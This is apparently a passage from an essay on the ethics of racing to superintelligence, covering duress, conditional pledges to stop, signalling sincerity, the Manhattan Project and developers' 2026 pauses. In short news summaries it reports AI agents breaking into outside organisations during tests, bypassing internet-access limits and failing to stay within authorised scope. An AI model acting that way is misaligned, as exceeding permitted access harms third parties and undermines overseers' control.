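For example, suppose that building costs 9 and that both players have a 90% chance of deploying safely. Going first is then worthwhile if the prize is above 10. Now suppose A thinks B's chance is only 85%, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. A will then go first for any prize above about 4.4. If the loss would be 200, A will go first even if the prize is worthless. So the more A fears a catastrophe, the more willing it is to deploy. B may make the same calculation with the percentages swapped, and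 then both will try to go first, though at most one of them is right about being safer.

Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman. But the model may make the race look worse than it is. In the model, if A holds back, B deploys at that same moment, so waiting never gives anyone more time to make the system safe.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a related objection to the argument that companies may mistreat emulated minds to keep up with competitors. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition they fear. The same is true of companies that race because others are racing.

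Developer A may still be the most careful. But a careless developer would probably say the same about itself, so outsiders have little reason to trust A's opinion of itself without evidence they can check. Recent events give reason to be sceptical of any company's claim to be the most careful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

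METR's original proposal for company safety policies, which Karnofsky quotes, set demanding conditions for the lesser-evil argument. A developer might continue if the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits that would apply to everyone. Karnofsky would now tone down some of this language. But the demand for candour seems right, because a company can hardly claim to be the lesser evil while telling the public that its work is safe.

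Anthropic says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", and Karnofsky doesn't think the company has gone ahead with a high-risk system so far. If they are right, Anthropic is explaining what it might do later and doesn't yet need the argument to defend its current conduct.

If A's argument succeeds, A is justified whether or not it would stop if B did. Its willingness to stop would only suggest that it is racing to keep B from leading rather than to make money. That evidence of motive has some value because outsiders have to rely partly on A's own estimates of the risk, and they would have less reason to trust those estimates if A wanted to race anyway. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can show they have contained the catastrophic risk. Karnofsky describes commitments like this as a way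 to signal intentions rather than a serious solution to the coordination problem.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If they do, A's argument for carrying on will have helped make its rivals as careless as A said they were.

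### Whether competition forces anyone to carry on

A developer that says competition leaves it no choice is claiming duress. In *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, Bruno (2022) describes a grocer, Dudley, whom mobsters threaten to beat up unless he fires Ralph, an excellent employee, and hires one of their relatives. Dudley gives in, and it seems harsh to blame him. The threat has to be serious in proportion to the wrong, whether it excuses Dudley or makes the firing permissible. The threat of a beating might excuse him for firing Ralph, but not for poisoning him.

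Criminal law is stricter. English courts accept duress as a defence only where someone faced a threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable way to avoid it, and never for murder. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, defendants can claim duress only if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted the threat of unlawful force. They cannot claim it if they recklessly put themselves in a position where threats were likely.

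Lost market share is nowhere near this serious. B is only selling a competing product, and hasn't threatened A or told it to build anything. The loss may also be smaller than A fears. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers to a market often do better than the first company, because they can learn from its research and face clearer regulation. This may be less true of AI if the leader can use its systems to build the next ones faster. But even bankruptcy would be a small loss compared with a one-percentage-point increase in the risk that everyone dies.

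A could reply that the threat it faces is B's system, which might kill everyone, including A's staff. That threat is certainly grave enough, but carrying on would have to reduce it, so A is relying on the lesser-evil argument again and has to defend its premises.

### The pauses of 2026

Duress also requires that there was no reasonable alternative. The events of July to September 2026 provide some evidence on whether a frontier developer can stop alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic both halted part of their work:

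- After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
- Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
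- In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It gave no end date, but said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.
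- OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The companies stopped some of their most important work without a treaty, and none of these decisions depended on a rival's promise to do the same. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest run, so the August pause doesn't seem to have left it unable to compete. "We can't stop alone" is therefore false if it means a company can't stop even for a few weeks.

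The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether a company could stop for years, since it can make up for two lost weeks fairly easily. Each company stopped only part of its work, and OpenAI stopped after failures it could hardly ignore, when it also had its own interest in avoiding another break-in. Neither company stopped because its next model would be too capable. In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any frontier company would unilaterally slow AI development by a significant amount because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, depending on what counts as significant.

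When a developer says it can't stop for longer, it usually means that it would lose its place at the frontier if it did. That would be a very large sacrifice, but it doesn't make stopping impossible. A developer could also pause for longer than a fortnight without stopping permanently. Some people have proposed that Anthropic pause for three months, let outsiders verify the pause and ask its rivals to join, because slower competitors couldn't catch up much in that time. Sceptics reply that a company can only make such a gesture once, and that it probably wouldn't lead to a global pause. A developer that claims it had no alternative should be able to explain why it rejected this one.

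### Choosing to enter the race

Duress is also no defence for someone who got into the situation through their own fault. In *R v Sharp*, an English case from 1987, a man joined a gang of robbers and took part in a raid in which the leader killed a sub-postmaster. He said he had wanted to pull out, but the leader had pointed a gun at his head. The court refused him the defence because he had joined voluntarily, knowing that the gang might put this kind of pressure on him.

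Founding an AI company is legal and often well meant, but founders can foresee the competitive pressure they will face. As Tan notes, Musk started xAI partly to counter OpenAI and Google, so he almost certainly expected to compete with them. A chief executive who takes over later has a slightly better claim to have inherited that pressure, but still chose to accept the job.

A founder might answer that a lifeguard who swims out to a drowning man also puts herself in danger by choice. If he grabs her and she has to kick him to get free, we don't blame her for having swum out. Entering the race could likewise be blameless if it was a reasonable attempt to make the race safer. Whether the attempt was reasonable depends on how well the premises of the lesser-evil argument were supported by what the founder knew at the time.

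Being at fault for the situation also weakens a justification less than it weakens an excuse. Suppose a man carelessly starts a fire and then breaks into his neighbour's shed to get a hose. He is right to break in, but he is still to blame for the fire. Similarly, a developer that should never have entered the race might be right to carry on now, but it would still be to blame for helping to start it.

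### Whether stopping alone is unfair

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to sacrifice more to help others than they would if everyone did their part. On his view, if the rich could end extreme poverty by each giving 5% of their income, a rich person wouldn't have to give 20% even if the others gave nothing.

Critics think this goes wrong in emergencies. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Peter Singer imagines a pond where children are drowning and there are as many adults as children. Each adult could save one child, but some walk away. If you have saved one child and could easily save another, it would be monstrous to go home because you had done your fair share. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argues that the unfairness is a matter between the people who share the duty, and that they shouldn't make those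 who need help suffer for it. On her view, you should save the second child and then complain about the adults who left.

Even if Murphy is right, his view does little to justify A in carrying on. If both developers ought to stop, stopping is A's own share. A would be taking up B's slack only if it did something extra, such as paying for B's safety research.

Murphy's limit depends on how much more A would lose by stopping alone than by stopping together with B. The first example assumed that A would lose the same amount whatever B did, in which case the limit doesn't excuse A from anything. Realistically, A would lose more by stopping alone because B would take its customers. Suppose A values its loss at 4 points of risk if both stop and at 10 if it stops alone. Murphy's limit would then excuse A from losing more than 4, but A would still have to make sacrifices worth up to 4, so it couldn't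 carry on as before. And if A has sincerely pledged to stop if B does, it has already said it would accept a loss of that size.

Murphy's limit, like Goodin's excuse, is about duties to help people, and it fits a duty not to endanger them just as badly. If one restaurant pays for proper refrigeration while the one next door serves unrefrigerated prawns at half the price, the careful restaurant has a complaint against its neighbour and the inspectors who do nothing, but not against the diners. It can't restore fairness by switching off its own fridge.

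Fairness matters when a certain amount of an activity is harmless. If a lake can support a catch of 100 tonnes and two boats may each take 50, it seems unfair to make one boat cut its catch to 30 because the other took 70. A developer could use this argument if the industry were entitled to impose some level of catastrophic risk and the developer had kept within its share. But the public has never agreed to any such level.

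### Whether governments have a better case

A government can make all these arguments more convincingly than a company. It has a duty to protect its citizens, whereas a company has no comparable duty to protect its market share. A rival state with superintelligence might conquer or coerce the country, which is much worse than bankruptcy. A country also can't avoid having rivals, while a founder could have chosen not to start a company.

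A government has alternatives that companies lack. It can restrict every developer in its territory, negotiate with other governments and pay for ways to verify an agreement. So a government has a weaker case than a company for saying that it had no option but to carry on.

A government's duty to its citizens also has limits. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that we may favour our compatriots when we help people, but that our duty not to harm foreigners is as strong as our duty not to harm each other. A government may vaccinate its own people first, but it may not test a dangerous vaccine on foreigners to keep its own people safe. Goodin makes a similar point in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). A state may tax and conscript its own citizens but not other people's, so in some respects it has to treat foreigners better.

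If an American race to superintelligence adds a percentage point to the risk of human extinction, about 96% of the people who bear that extra risk live outside the United States and have no vote in the matter. The government might reply that these people would be worse off if China won. That could be true, but the government would then be defending the race as the lesser evil for humanity, so it would have to count foreigners' lives equally and could not give extra weight to Americans because of its special duty to them.

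Americans also may not want this kind of protection. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, so the result deserves some caution.

Racing may not even protect a country's citizens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to win partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls that fear reasonable, but agrees with Katzke and Futerman's concerns about war and about dictatorship at home. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too, and conclude that it isn't in the country's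 own interest.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the work of Roussel and colleagues, explains why ordinary arms races are a poor guide to AI competition. A missile mainly endangers the enemy, and the danger to the country that builds it comes from the enemy's response. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its builder directly, so a state could want a moratorium for purely selfish reasons.

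In their model, two states each decide whether to race, with a 15% chance that the winner's system ends in catastrophe, or to pause and develop safely. Let *C* be how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Let *W* be the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, let σ be the uncertainty about the technology, and let *q* be the chance that the state would lose if both made the same choice. A state does better to pause when its rival pauses if

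*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1

and it does better to pause even when its rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1

For evenly matched states, *q* is one half, and the formulas give these values of *C*:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
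| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

In the first situation, a government that thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good could truthfully say it would stop if its rival did. If it thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, it should stop whatever its rival does. Human extinction would presumably be worse than that. On these figures, a government that believes in a 15% risk of extinction can't say it is racing to protect its citizens.

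Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared catastrophe won't deter anyone once the race is under way. The two models differ mainly in what waiting achieves. Tan assumes the rival will deploy at once and at the same risk, while Roussel and colleagues assume a state that pauses might still win and would then win safely. Tan's assumption fits a rival that is about to deploy. While both sides are still years from deploying, waiting could achieve more, and a government has less reason to think its restraint would be wasted.

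Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single rational agent, which they admit is a simplification. An American administration faces an election every four years and may gain from looking strong now, even if the country would be safer with a moratorium. If so, the government is racing for its own political benefit, and its duty to protect its citizens counts against racing.

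## What a genuinely willing developer or government would do

Goodin's excuse applies only to a developer that really would stop if its rivals did. Nobody can observe whether it would while the rivals continue. But people who intend to do something under a certain condition often have to prepare before the condition holds, and outsiders can look for signs of that preparation.

### What a conditional intention requires in advance

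In *Conditional Intentions*, Ferrero (2009) distinguishes two meanings of "I will do it if C happens." The speaker may be predicting that they would form an intention once C happened, or they may already have an intention whose content includes the condition. Only the second is a conditional intention. Anthropic's June forecast that it would slow down is closer to a prediction, and a prediction doesn't commit the company to do anything in the meantime.

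An intention does, even a conditional one. Ferrero rejects the idea that it lies suspended until C happens. He thinks it is in force from the moment someone adopts it, with the same rational requirements as any other intention:

- You have to take the steps you think necessary to be ready if C happens.
- You can't intend to do something if C happens while believing that you would then be unable to do it.
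- The intention has to fit with your other plans.

Suppose developer A intends to stop if developer B stops, but has borrowed heavily against the revenue from its next three models. If stopping would bankrupt A, its plans are inconsistent unless it has a way out of those debts. If A's chief executive believes the board would fire anyone who tried to stop, she can wish for A to stop but can't coherently intend to stop it.

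For Ferrero, how much preparation is reasonable depends on how likely the condition is, how much is at stake and how burdensome the preparation would be. If the condition is unlikely and the action unimportant, it may be enough to do little more than keep the option open. A developer might well think a joint stop is unlikely, but it could hardly think one is unimportant.

Ferrero also separates conditions that make an action possible from conditions under which the agent chooses to perform it. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Donna Elvira sings that she will tear out her faithless lover's heart if she finds him and he doesn't return to her. She can't do it without finding him, but she chooses to spare him if he returns. B's stopping is usually the second kind of condition, because A could stop anyway. So we can fairly ask A why it chose that condition, and Ferrero thinks the answers to such questions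 affect how much we blame people. "Because stopping alone would put everyone in more danger" is a better answer than "because we would lose our customers".

If a developer pledges to stop if its rivals stop, and they never do, it hasn't broken its pledge, but it hasn't carried it out either, so it can't claim credit for keeping its word. Ferrero discusses a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive. Killing him wouldn't carry out that intention. It would only make it moot, just as the developer's pledge is moot if its rivals never stop.

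These requirements don't include wanting the condition to hold. Another character in the opera, Masetto, intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, but would much rather he didn't try. These attitudes are consistent, so A could likewise sincerely intend to stop if B did while hoping that B never will. Any duty A has to help bring about a joint stop must come from ethics, since having a conditional intention doesn't create one.

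*What are Conditional Intentions?* (Ludwig, 2015) gives a slightly different account, in which a conditional intention commits someone to a contingency plan for a condition that is still unsettled but that they can find out about without undue difficulty. A pledge whose condition nobody can yet verify fits this account poorly, because A doesn't have much of a plan if it has no way of learning whether B has stopped.

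### Whether an untested intention earns credit

A willing developer might complain that it is unlucky. If its rival had agreed to stop, the developer would have stopped too, and people would admire it for that.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses this kind of luck in *Moral Luck* (1979). A man who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930, might have become a camp officer if he had stayed. We blame the officer and not the emigrant, although the difference between them may be luck. Nagel finds this troubling but thinks we do judge people by what they do, not just by what they would have done in other circumstances.

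In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman argues that someone who would freely have done wrong can be as much to blame as someone who did, although there may be nothing the first person is to blame *for*. If praise works the same way, a developer that really would stop deserves as much credit as one that has stopped.

A developer that relies on this argument also has to accept responsibility for what it would do if it fell behind, if its money ran out, or if a rival offered a joint stop a week before a profitable launch. It probably doesn't know what it would do in those situations, even if it believes it would act well, as the emigrant in Argentina presumably believed he would have in Germany.

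Nagel's emigrant also did nothing harmful in Argentina, whereas developer A is building something dangerous. Even if A deserved full credit for its willingness to stop, building it would still have to be judged separately.

### Why saying it proves little

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and binds the speaker to nothing. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) how little it can reveal, even when everyone would like to cooperate. His game, with AI developers in place of his players, has these payoffs, A's first:

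| | B stops | B carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A carries on | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is an assurance game, since each developer does best by matching the other. Suppose A promises to stop. If A means it, A wants B to believe it, because they will then both get 9. If A distrusts B and has already decided to carry on, A still wants B to believe the promise, because A will get 8 if B stops and only 7 if B doesn't. A would make the promise in either case, so B learns nothing from it.

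The same is true of the invented risk figures. If B stops while A carries on, the risk falls from 10% to 9%, and some of B's customers will probably move to A. A would then gain from both the lower risk and the extra customers, even if it had no intention of stopping.

Real people seem to be more trustworthy than Aumann's argument implies. When Gary Charness tested it with volunteers in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), messages helped them cooperate far more than the argument would suggest, though less when senders had to choose their action before writing the message. A developer that makes its pledge during a training run is more like the senders who chose first.

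Aumann's argument also applies less strongly to a detailed offer. If the offer requires A and B to stop on the same day, with inspectors in both buildings, an insincere A would gain very little from B's acceptance, because A would have to stop or be caught. But if A is confident that B will refuse, it gives up nothing by making even a detailed offer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an observer should learn from a pledge:

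P(sincere | evidence) = P(evidence | sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose 50 of 100 developers are sincere, and 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the insincere ones would make a conditional pledge. Then 45 sincere and 40 insincere developers would make it, so a developer who pledges has about a 53% chance of being sincere. If 60% of the sincere developers but only 10% of the insincere ones would make a particular sacrifice, then 30 sincere and 5 insincere developers would make it, and a developer who does has about an 86% chance of being sincere.

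| What the developer does | Sincere developers | Insincere developers | Chance it is sincere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the pledge | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Doesn't make the pledge | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Performs the costly act | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Doesn't perform the costly act | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Makes the pledge but doesn't perform the act | 18 | 36 | 33% |

The last row assumes that, within each group, developers that make the pledge are as likely to perform the act as those that don't. If a developer makes the pledge but doesn't perform the act, observers end up more doubtful of its willingness than they were before the pledge.

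The strength of a sacrifice as evidence of sincerity depends on how much less likely an insincere developer would be to make it, not on its size. Observers learn little from an expensive pause if the law required it, or if a scandal would have forced any company to pause.

### The scientists who feared a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a rare case in which a rival dropped out. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. He convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He says in his 1985 memoir (quoted in the blog post *leaving manhatten project*, 2005) that he never imagined using the bomb, even against the Germans.

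The Allies found out gradually that there was no race. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943. At about that time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too great an effort. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to rule one out while any definite possibility remained. By June, the Secretary of War was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense. In November, the scientific head of the mission that searched captured German laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the following spring.

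Rotblat's reason for staying was weakening too. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. The remark shocked Rotblat. He also began to think that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. But he says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he carried on, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

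Towards the end of 1944, Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave the Manhattan Project. The security service at Los Alamos responded with a dossier that made him out to be a Soviet spy. He refuted it, but the chief of intelligence still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and is generally remembered as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

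He wondered why the others for whom Germany had been the main motive didn't leave as well. From conversations before and after, Rotblat gathered several reasons:

- The most common was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
- Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peacetime.
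- Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers.

He adds that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

None of these reasons concerned Germany. People who had joined because of a rival found other reasons to stay after the rival was gone. A developer whose competitors stopped would also have many reasons to continue, such as a nearly finished model or the diseases it might cure. When Amodei argued against a pause in November 2026, two of his three reasons would still have applied if every rival had stopped.

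Staying wasn't always hypocritical, since the war with Japan was a real reason to continue and some people used their position to object from inside. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project out of fear of Germany, organised a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms. Rotblat was also reconstructing his colleagues' motives, sometimes long afterwards, and he admits he can't guarantee he would behave differently another time. Still, the episode is a reason to put the prior probability of sincerity below 50%. If only 20 developers in 100 are sincere, the pledge raises the chance that a developer is sincere to 22%, and the act that requires a sacrifice raises it to 60%.

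The Manhattan Project also shows that much depends on who decides whether the rival has stopped. Groves required proof that only the occupation of Germany could provide, while Rotblat left when he heard that the German project was over. If developer A alone judges whether B has stopped, it can always ask for more evidence.

### What a willing party owes while it waits

Since Masetto's kind of intention is coherent, we need a separate argument that A should help bring about the stop it says it is waiting for. The philosopher Baylor Johnson offers one in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). He considers people who are using up a shared resource, such as a pasture. One person's restraint usually achieves nothing, because the others can use whatever that person leaves. Johnson concludes that each person's duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone, and to keep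 to it once it exists, rather than to cut back alone.

Johnson's argument may appeal to a developer with a conditional pledge because it allows A to carry on until there is an agreement, but it also obliges A to work for one. If A does nothing towards a joint stop, it fails in the main duty that Johnson leaves it. His reason for excusing unilateral restraint also applies poorly to A on the original figures, where A could remove a percentage point of risk by itself.

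Marion Hourdequin replied in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010) that people should reduce their own greenhouse gas emissions as well as campaign for limits. One of her reasons is integrity, because someone who campaigns for limits in public but ignores them at home has inconsistent commitments. The other, which draws on Confucian thought, is that people learn from one another's example what is normal and possible, rather than choosing in isolation and taking everyone else's behaviour as given.

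Setting an example should matter more among a handful of developers than among billions of consumers. Amodei relies on this in what he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi complains that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to compete on safety. Rivals that copy A's evaluations may also copy its training schedule.

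In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins discusses a problem close to Estlund's puzzle of plural obligation. A and B together can't have a duty to stop, because they have no shared way of making decisions and so aren't an agent. Collins argues that each individual in such a case has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and the group then acquires the duty. For A and B, that would mean forming a body with the authority to say when a stop begins, whether both are observing it and when it ends. It isn't enough for A to be willing to join a body that someone else sets up.

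Several more specific duties follow from these arguments and from what Ferrero says about preparation.

A willing developer would state a condition for stopping that others can check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Satellites could later count missiles to verify the arms treaties that Amodei takes as his model, but nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. A developer that pledges to stop "when rivals slow down" therefore needs to specify what rivals would have to do and what evidence it would accept.

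A willing developer would also prepare to stop by negotiating contracts that allow for a halt, setting aside enough money to pay staff during one, and securing its models so that nobody can steal them in the meantime. It should also plan how to use the time. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. A developer that believes this should have a list of experiments ready.

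A willing developer or government would let inspectors in before any agreement exists, so that it could prove it had stopped if it later did. It wouldn't lobby against laws or treaties that would meet its condition by making its rivals stop. A company is free to oppose a badly drafted bill, but if it opposes every draft, observers may reasonably conclude that it doesn't want the condition to be met.

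A genuinely willing developer would also slow down when it would lose little by doing so. Suppose A could lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points by waiting a month before each release, and considers the delay as bad as a 0.1-point increase in risk. B's refusal to stop altogether doesn't give A a reason to skip the wait. The steps that require the least sacrifice are the easiest to demand of A, but they are also the weakest evidence of its sincerity, since an insincere developer could easily take them too.

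### What developers had delivered by December 2026

The clearest progress was on inspection. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, about a month after Amodei promised it. METR will publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

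Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits. The other evaluators have less access, and the biosecurity group SecureBio, for instance, needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators.

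Even so, this is better evidence of willingness than a pledge, because an insincere company would be reluctant to let outsiders watch its training and publish what they found. The arrangement does less to bring a joint stop closer, because METR's team at Anthropic can't tell Anthropic whether anyone else has stopped. Rivals would have to accept similar teams, as Altman promised OpenAI would. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed, companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and such a partnership could be much shallower than METR's.

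In June, Anthropic also promised to spend the following months organising talks with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies about better options for coordination. This is the sort of work Johnson and Collins would ask of it. The industry had discussed three pacing proposals by October, but that doesn't show who arranged the discussions or whether they came from Anthropic's promise. A published account of who took part and what they proposed would be stronger evidence, and would take the company little effort.

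Neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor the delay to its next model, which moved the start of training from November to January, depended on what its rivals did. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, treated the delay as the news in Amodei's November essay. But the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. In the prospectus, Anthropic described the delay as protection against the theft of its models and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

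Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Outsiders can't tell how much it postponed, because only the company's documents show when it had meant to start. It also kept releasing products, with new versions of Claude in September and November. Its share price rose about 7% on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to protect its models from theft. If 80% of sincere developers and 50% of insincere ones would have accepted such a delay, then the delay raises the probability that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to about 62%. Those numbers are invented, but it is hard to see how the delay could justify the 86% in the earlier example.

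The blog post also mentions a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a good part of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic gave up far more than six weeks of training. But he is estimating his own company's loss, and a developer can keep using a model internally while delaying its release.

The 14-day wait exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides what counts as such research. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the November essay, he thought slowing only to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start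 of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei has argued that slowing self-improvement from an extremely fast rate to a somewhat fast one would give up relatively little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. If he is right, a willing developer has little reason to delay slowing down. However, he was describing an agreement between governments, and a company that slows alone can lose ground that it would keep if everyone slowed together. Anthropic's choices roughly indicate how large it thinks this difference is. It waits 14 days by itself but wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90, so it is willing to wait the other 46 to 76 days only if its rivals do too.

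American antitrust law may forbid competing developers from agreeing to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. A joint pause looks like such an agreement. Even if a court did weigh the pause's benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling their argument an attack on the basic policy of the law. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

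A developer can reasonably cite antitrust law as a reason for not signing a joint pause tomorrow, but not as a reason for failing to act alone. The law covers agreements, and a company that pauses by itself hasn't made one. Altman was right that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to do that, but a conditional pledge promises only a reciprocal stop, and his answer doesn't solve the antitrust problem for that kind.

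A willing developer would therefore try to get the antitrust obstacle removed. Felstead suggests that the antitrust agencies, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration, could explain when they would tolerate a pause for safety. He thinks a statute would be cleaner. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law and couldn't be accused of conspiring. A statute would also partly answer Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objects to letting a few powerful labs write the rules among themselves under an antitrust waiver.

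Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with independent audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and broader pacing of frontier AI development. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly even if they comply with federal law. Companies trying to avoid regulation don't usually ask for this much of it. But the proposal was still an outline in December, and Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill will be a better test of its willingness to be regulated.

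Amodei's approach to China is harder to square with wanting a worldwide stop. The New Indian Express observes that he asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead through tighter controls on chips. It applies the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard that sees a chance to overtake gives up if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. He could answer that a larger lead lets democracies slow down for longer. That may be true, but a larger lead prepares for a world in which China carries on, and does little to persuade China to stop.

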